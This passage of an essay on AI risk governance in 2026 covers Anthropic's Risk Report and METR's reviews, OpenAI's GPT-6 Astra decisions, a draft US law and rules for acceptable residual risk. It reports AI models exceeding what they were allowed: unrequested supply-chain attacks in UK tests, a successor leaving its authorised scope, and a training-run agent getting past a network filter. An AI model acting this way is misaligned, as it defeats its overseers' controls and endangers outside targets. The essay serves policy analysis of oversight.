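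The same report exposed a gap in the safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its filters against biological weapons were off. Anthropic then downgraded its February verdict. The embarrassing gap came out because the policy requires each report to cover any departures from the safeguards described in the last one.

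Words such as "low" are hard to compare with a threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight main claims about misaligned models. According to two of them, a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose such a misalignment would lead to catastrophe unless something stopped it. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk is 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is about 2.3%. Readers who accept both claims could therefore arrive at risk estimates that differ more than fivefold.

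Outside reviewers have since examined parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

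METR had much better access for a second review, published on November 5, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A model can therefore cross a fixed capability threshold even when everyone agrees that its overall risk is low, and an if-then rule would still require new safeguards.

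Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September on similar grounds. It kept the previous version's biological safeguards. It also continued to rate the risk from automated research as low, and reported that outside testing by METR was consistent with that rating. It repeated the change in its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". Its case for release rested on evidence that the risk was small, with some acknowledged uncertainty, and did not depend on large benefits. Anthropic has not yet had to defend a release it considered highly dangerous, so nobody knows how it would weigh the benefits in that situation.

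### OpenAI's decisions in September 2026

OpenAI faced a harder decision with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, and the company had already treated earlier models as "High" as a precaution. On September 1, it classified Astra as its first model at the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

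OpenAI used a fixed threshold to classify Astra, but crossing it led to restrictions instead of a ban. OpenAI based the release on the claim that these restrictions would work. Limiting access also involves some weighing of benefits, since OpenAI could have eliminated the risk from outside use by giving the model to nobody. Ordinary customers get most of the benefit, while the testers get the potentially most harmful functions under closer control. This division seems sensible if the filters work.

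The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulations with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web reported both figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The 29.2% figure is not the failure probability of the released system, but it does rule out an argument that the model would be safe without its safeguards.

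Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision rested on evidence of danger. The reported reason did not weigh that danger against lost sales or competitors' possible actions, although OpenAI may have considered both. Treating the model differently from its predecessor is reasonable, because a company can refuse a user's dangerous request more easily than it can filter the actions of a model that exceeds its instructions while doing permitted work.

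OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which would move the decision earlier. Training itself can be dangerous. On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. Because the new model doesn't exist before training, the safety case would have to rely on evidence about earlier models and the controls around the run. Like any safety case, it would also need a limit on the remaining risk, and OpenAI's proposal would change little if each developer set its own limit.

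### A fixed limit in a draft law

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's representatives were privately promoting a draft law in October 2026. It would let the American government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block the model, and no other department could suspend one.

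The limit depends on how large and how imminent the harm is, regardless of any benefits. As reported, it doesn't specify a probability, so judges would have to decide how likely a harm must be to count as a foreseeable risk. A model certain to cause $900 million in damage would be below the limit, while one with a 10% chance of causing $2 billion might be above it, even though its expected damage is only $200 million. Risk that builds up slowly might never count as imminent, and neither might the risk from a series of releases that are each fairly safe but dangerous in total.

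Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the government within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable", but weaker than a competing bill in the House of Representatives. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts the bill would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override.

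### One release under seven rules

The rules give different answers even for the simple release discussed earlier, where the failure probability is 3% and an extra safeguard costs 0.8 units and prevents 0.3 units of expected harm.

| Rule | Must the developer add the safeguard? | What settles whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No | Whether the total is above 0 |
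| British rule, with k at 3 | Yes | An upper limit on risk, then the cost of further safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, on a literal reading | The provider's judgment, for each hazard and overall |
| EU code of practice | Only if the risk is unacceptable without it | Criteria the company set in advance |
| Anthropic's policy before 2026 | Only if the model's abilities call for it | Whether the required safeguards are in place |
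| Anthropic's policy since 2026 | Only if its own plans or its rivals' conduct call for it | A published judgment about risks and benefits |
| Draft American law | No | Whether a judge finds a large and imminent harm |

If the safeguard cost 0.2 instead, expected-value reasoning would also support adding it, and the release would be worth +0.18 with the safeguard. Expected-value reasoning and the British rule therefore disagree most sharply over safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent, but not grossly more.
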